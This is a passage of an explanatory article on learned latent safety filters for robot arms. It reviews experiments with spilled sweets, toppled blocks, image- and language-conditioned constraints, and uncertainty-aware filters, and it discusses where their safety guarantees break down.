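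The encoder also receives the previous prediction, $\hat{z}_t$, which can carry information about motion. A photograph of a cup beside a laptop looks the same whether the cup is at rest or moving at 1 m/s. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) handles the same ambiguity by encoding a short sequence of frames. It uses images to predict whether a given controller will succeed or fail, but does not correct the controller.

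The training recordings can include successes, random movements and failures. Nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from a near-spill, because the method later computes how to do so.

The next step is to label the images in which a failure is visible. A small network then learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones. Training minimises

$$\text{mean}_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\; \delta - \ell(z)\} \;+\; \text{mean}_{\text{failed}} \max\{0,\; \delta + \ell(z)\}$$

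which penalises any safe image that scores below $\delta$ and any failed image that scores above $-\delta$. Without the positive constant $\delta$, the network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image a score of zero.

The labels mark only failures that have already happened. To find the states that lead to them, the method computes a safety value function over latent states:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_{u}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat{z}')\big]\right\}$$

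Here $\hat{z}'$ is the predicted next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which ensures that the equation has a single solution. Solving it on a grid is impractical because even the latent state for a simple car has 544 numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The algorithm tries actions inside the world model and uses the predicted results to gradually improve an estimate of $V$ and a fallback policy. These predicted sequences, called imagined rollouts, let the robot learn from thousands of simulated spills without causing real ones.

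At run time, the filter encodes the latest images and predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If the value of that state is not above a threshold, the filter switches to the fallback policy. In theory the threshold is zero, but Nakamura and colleagues note that designers often choose a positive one to allow for errors and delays. They set it at 0.3 on a real robot arm.

### A car with a known answer

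Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem they could solve exactly. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s, can go straight or turn at a fixed rate, and must avoid a round obstacle with a 50-centimetre radius. The latent filter received only images and the car's heading, and learned from 2,000 random drives. The researchers compared it with a filter that used the same kind of reinforcement learning but received the car's true position, its dynamics and the obstacle's location.

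| | Latent filter | Filter with the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe, as a share of all states | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe, as a share of all states | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Starts from which the fallback policy avoided the obstacle | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The exact solution avoids the obstacle from all 250 starting states, while the latent filter's fallback policy crashed from 4 per cent of them. Learning from images therefore made performance only slightly worse here, but the policy still crashed even though the problem was very simple and the training data were thorough.

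In another test, the recordings contained no right turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That mistake makes a robot too cautious, but gaps in the data can also make it not cautious enough.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

The next simulation had a robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a rule against contact would have been useless. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the learned margin detected nothing wrong until step 28, when they had fallen.

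The reward for the arm's task policy already included a penalty for toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues ran the policy alone, with their filter, and with SQRL, a method based on constrained Markov decision processes. SQRL estimates the risk of a later violation and overrides any action whose risk exceeds a limit. The table gives percentages of 50 runs.

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
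|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The latent filter cut failures from 18 to 10 without stopping the arm from finishing its task. With so few runs, some of that difference could be luck. SQRL came close to that few failures only with a limit so strict that the arm rarely finished.

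The experiment closest to the coffee cup used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of random actions, 150 demonstrations that picked up the bag without a spill and 150 that spilled sweets on the table, and labelled the spills by hand. They then trained a policy to spill often, using demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With the bag unsealed, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24 per cent of the contents. The unfiltered policy often lost about 85 per cent.

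The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. A person operating the arm remotely could also move the bag freely, except that the filter slowed sideways swings and blocked sharp upward pulls on the closed end.

The researchers then replayed a movement known to cause a spill, under conditions missing from the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar but that the world model could not predict how they would move. A filter trained with a ceramic mug might also fail with a paper cup that buckles in the gripper.

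### Showing the robot what to avoid

Each of these filters has one failure set, fixed during training. If the laptop's owner puts a manuscript on the table and wants the arm to keep coffee away from it, somebody has to label new images and compute a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome.

The filter encodes the picture as a latent state $z_c$ and treats any state too similar to it as a failure. Similarity between raw latent states is a poor measure, since two images can look alike in ways unrelated to safety. The researchers therefore trained another network, a projector, to keep the features that matter for safety. The value function $V(z; z_c)$ takes both the current state and the picture as inputs. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the recordings and treats each as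 the outcome to avoid, so the recordings need no failure labels. The projector does need labels, which on the real robot came from object positions in 300 recorded sequences.

The user also has to set a threshold for how similar is too similar. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, using pairs of images that a person would say show the same failure. On the real robot, the threshold was meant to recognise at least 90 per cent of such pairs. That guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the value function, which can have its own errors.

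In the car benchmark, the adjustable filter classified 8.2 per cent of unsafe states as safe, averaged over 50 pictures of different places to avoid. A filter trained for a single obstacle misclassified 4.1 per cent, but the researchers tested it only on that obstacle. The adjustable filter's fallback policy kept the car safe from 92.4 per cent of starting states, and the single-obstacle filter's policy did so from 90.8 per cent. Without the projector, the adjustable filter classified 48 per cent of unsafe states as safe.

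A real robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush while the filter kept them out of a region shown in a picture. The researchers replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions, and the chocolates came too close in under 2 per cent of the recorded states. The operator could sweep freely elsewhere. In a sweep through three regions, the filter's safety value for each picture resembled that of a filter trained for that region alone, which suggests that it enforced only the region in the picture. It also recognised a region between two of these, which none of the three specialised filters did.

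Agrawal and colleagues say that their method adapts only to images in the world model's training data, although the in-between region was new to the specialised filters. The labels also measured where objects were, so a picture of chocolates on the manuscript could specify where the arm should not sweep, but a picture of spilled coffee would need a projector trained to recognise spills.

### Telling the robot what to avoid

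A hazard is easier to describe in a sentence than to show in a picture, especially when the accident hasn't happened. Robot policies may fail to follow safety instructions unlike those in their training data, so *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the sentence to a separate filter instead of adding it to the robot's task instruction. An existing robot model, π0.5, turns the camera images, the sentence and the robot's joint readings into one latent state, which the filter uses to estimate the safety value of each proposed action. When the filter rejects an action, it samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the original that passes.

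The training examples came from a simulator. In two tasks, placing a block and wiping a table, the scene contained a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. Each episode included a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle", that named one or two of these objects, and the simulator counted a failure if the robot came too close to a named object. In a third task, the sentence named the coloured block to grasp next, while the robot's usual controller always reached for a wrong one. The table compares results with the filter, without a filter, and with a version of the filter that received the objects' true positions and a direct code for the constraint. All numbers are percentages from 50 scenes per task.

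| Task and measure | No filter | Images and a sentence | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing: hit a named object | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| Placing: finished the task | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Wiping: hit a named object | 84 | 72 | 48 |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62 | 6 | 9 |
| Stacking three blocks: grasped in the right order | 0 | 80 | 82 |
| Stacking four blocks: grasped in the right order | 0 | 64 | 94 |

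The stacking results show that a sentence can redirect the robot, but the filter is still poor at preventing collisions. In the wiping task, it prevented few of them and almost stopped the robot from cleaning. The version given true positions also did badly there, so better vision alone would not solve the problem.

To test whether the filter also enforced constraints nobody had requested, the researchers steered the robot towards a named object in one run and an unnamed object in another. A perfect filter would always allow contact with the unnamed object and never with the named one. In the placing task, the robot touched the unnamed object in 74 per cent of runs and the named one in 26 per cent. In the wiping task, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. The filter responded to the sentence, but it also blocked many movements the sentence allowed.

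In the placing task, the difference almost disappeared for objects missing from the filter's training, with contact in 60 per cent of runs for unnamed objects and 52 per cent for named ones. In the wiping task, the figures were 70 and 56 per cent. Tabbara and colleagues describe this as partial transfer, which seems generous for the placing task. Transfer was better for stacking. With new colours, the filter led the robot to the right blocks in 82 per cent of three-block runs, but in only 44 per cent of four-block runs.

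All of these constraints involve approaching or avoiding an object. "Don't spill the coffee" is a different type, and Tabbara and colleagues say their filter cannot yet generalise across types.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The theorem for safety filters requires an accurate monitor, but every part of a latent filter's monitor is learned. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed latent value function would provide assurance only relative to the data used for the world model and the failure labels.

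A world model needs some examples of failures in its training data to predict them. The Skittles experiment needed 150 spills, which are easy to stage. Researchers could also pour water over a broken laptop, but they cannot let a toddler be scalded to collect data. Sinha and colleagues point out that teaching robots about dangerous situations may itself endanger people, and that recordings of robots mostly show successes. World models could generate the missing examples, but they struggle to predict events absent from their training data.

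Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could replace people as labellers. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2 per cent of the safe states but only 56.4 per cent of the failures. If it labelled 100 images of coffee on a keyboard with similar accuracy, it would mark about 44 as safe, and a filter trained on those labels would learn to allow such spills. Several other models labelled almost everything safe. Another recognised 85.6 per cent of the failures but also labelled most safe states as failures.

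**Details missing from the latent state.** *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that a latent filter relies on the latent state containing the features that matter for safety. An ordinary camera may be unable to detect whether coffee is scalding. The encoder can also discard details the camera recorded, such as a thin line of liquid near the rim. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can then share one latent state, so the filter must either block both or allow both. Designers can include safety labels when they train the world model, or train a separate encoder on those labels, but neither method can recover what the sensors never measured.

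**An approximate value function.** Reinforcement learning only estimates $V$, and the discount factor changes what it estimates. Suppose that the margin is 1 in every safe state and −1 after a failure. If the robot cannot avoid failing in $n$ steps, the recursion gives

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^n$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, this value is positive whenever the failure is at least 14 steps away, which is less than a second at 15 steps per second. In the earlier example of gentle braking, an arm moving at 1 m/s can no longer avoid failure when it is 95 centimetres from the laptop, but the failure is still about 23 steps away. The value is 0.39, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 would let the arm carry on at full speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −0.59, so the filter intervenes. But each round of the calculation is then guaranteed to remove only 1 per cent of the remaining error instead of 5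 per cent, so learning can take much longer.

A margin learned by a classifier tends to jump from safe to failed, so the value function can jump too, and the filter may switch suddenly to its fallback policy. With a full cup, that switch could cause the spill it was meant to prevent. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) limits how sharply the margin can change and trains the value function on a mixture of policies, so that the filter can make smaller corrections. The paper acknowledges that learned latent states, learned dynamics and approximate reinforcement learning still rule out a formal guarantee.

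The latent recursion also leaves out the imaginary opponent in the earlier safety game, so the filter doesn't account for someone bumping the arm if the recordings never show it. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could replace the average over predictions with conditional value at risk or with the worst of several sampled predictions.

### When the world model imagines a safe outcome

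A world model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to stay out of a rectangular region absent from the training data. When the world model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the region as safe.

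Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. Where data are plentiful they should agree, and where data are scarce they often differ. The method measures disagreement $d$ as the uncertainty of the networks' combined prediction minus their average individual uncertainty. If all the networks predict that a block is equally likely to fall left or right, $d$ is low because they agree that the outcome is random. If some predict with confidence that the block will fall and others that it will stand, $d$ is high. The new margin is

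$$\tilde{\ell}(z, d) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(d_{\max} - d)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It becomes negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds $d_{\max}$. The value function then steers the robot away from both.

Conformal prediction sets $d_{\max}$ so that the filter rarely flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but it does not guarantee that the filter will flag every unfamiliar one. In a car test whose training data contained no failures, the filter identified 95 per cent of unsafe states. Raising $d_{\max}$ by 0.3 reduced this to 43 per cent.

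Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The table gives percentages from 1,000 starting positions.

| Method | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes randomness | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

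Penalising disagreement cut the ordinary filter's failures by a third. The version that also penalised randomness failed slightly less often, but left the task unfinished in more than a quarter of runs. In Jenga tests on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, and UNISafe failed less often than the ordinary latent filter.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a car driving normally, then added a slippery region where the car went 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement hardly changed there, and the car hit an obstacle even with UNISafe. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when its value estimates become inconsistent with one another. It also failed, because the estimates all came from the same wrong model.

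Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the camera then records. The difference is the prediction error, $e_t = \|z_t - \hat{z}_t\|$. From recent errors, their filter calculates a radius $q$ and uses the lowest safety value within that distance of the next prediction:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}\| \le q} V(z)$$

If the coffee arm slides further than predicted, $q$ grows and the filter intervenes earlier. When predictions are accurate, $q$ shrinks and the filter restricts the arm less.

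Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs across four filters. When they fed the world model delayed camera images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing throws as theirs. In a simulation where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures once they disturbed the world model, but it often stalled, and Cao and Bansal's filter completed more runs safely.

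The theorem for their method limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. With the settings from the vase experiment, the error exceeds the radius in at most $0.3 + 17/T$ of the $T$ steps, and this bound holds in at least 95 per cent of runs. For a run of 100 steps, the bound is 47 per cent. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and offers no formal safety guarantee. It works only if a prediction goes visibly wrong while there is still time to act, and the robot may not detect that a cup is fuller than predicted until coffee has spilled on the keyboard.

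### Which coffee failures a filter could prevent

None of these experiments used a liquid, so the evidence for the coffee arm is indirect. The table gives the closest results.

| Possible failure | Could a latent filter prevent it now? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp movement spills the coffee | Often, if trained with that kind of cup | Skittles spilled in 4 of 15 runs instead of 11 |
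| The arm knocks over something beside the cup | Sometimes | Toppled blocks fell from 36 to 20 per cent of simulated runs |
| The arm puts the cup on a manuscript that the owner has pictured | Perhaps, if the training images include similar scenes | Chocolates stayed out of pictured regions on a real table |
| The arm hits an object that the owner has named | Not reliably | Collisions fell from 76 to 46 per cent in one simulated task and from 84 to 72 in another |
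| The arm hands a scalding cup to a toddler | Unknown | No test, and a camera may not show the heat |
| The arm serves milk to someone with an allergy | No | The allergy does not appear in the images |

The case for learned safety filters is strongest for preventing spills, because the Skittles tests used a real robot and a hazard that nobody had written as an equation. Kim and colleagues call such filters indispensable empirical safeguards, even without strict analytic guarantees. A conventional filter remains the better choice for keeping the cup out of the space above a laptop, wherever the robot can locate the laptop accurately, because the filter's designer can write down and check that constraint.

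The Skittles result also came from a policy that the researchers had trained to spill. If an arm spilled once in 1,000 trips and a filter prevented the same share of those spills, the arm would still spill about 1.3 times a year at ten trips a day, down from 3.7. An owner who accepts a risk of one in 10,000 per trip would need far more evidence than 15 runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below that level would take about 30,000 trips without a spill, or more than eight years at ten trips a day.
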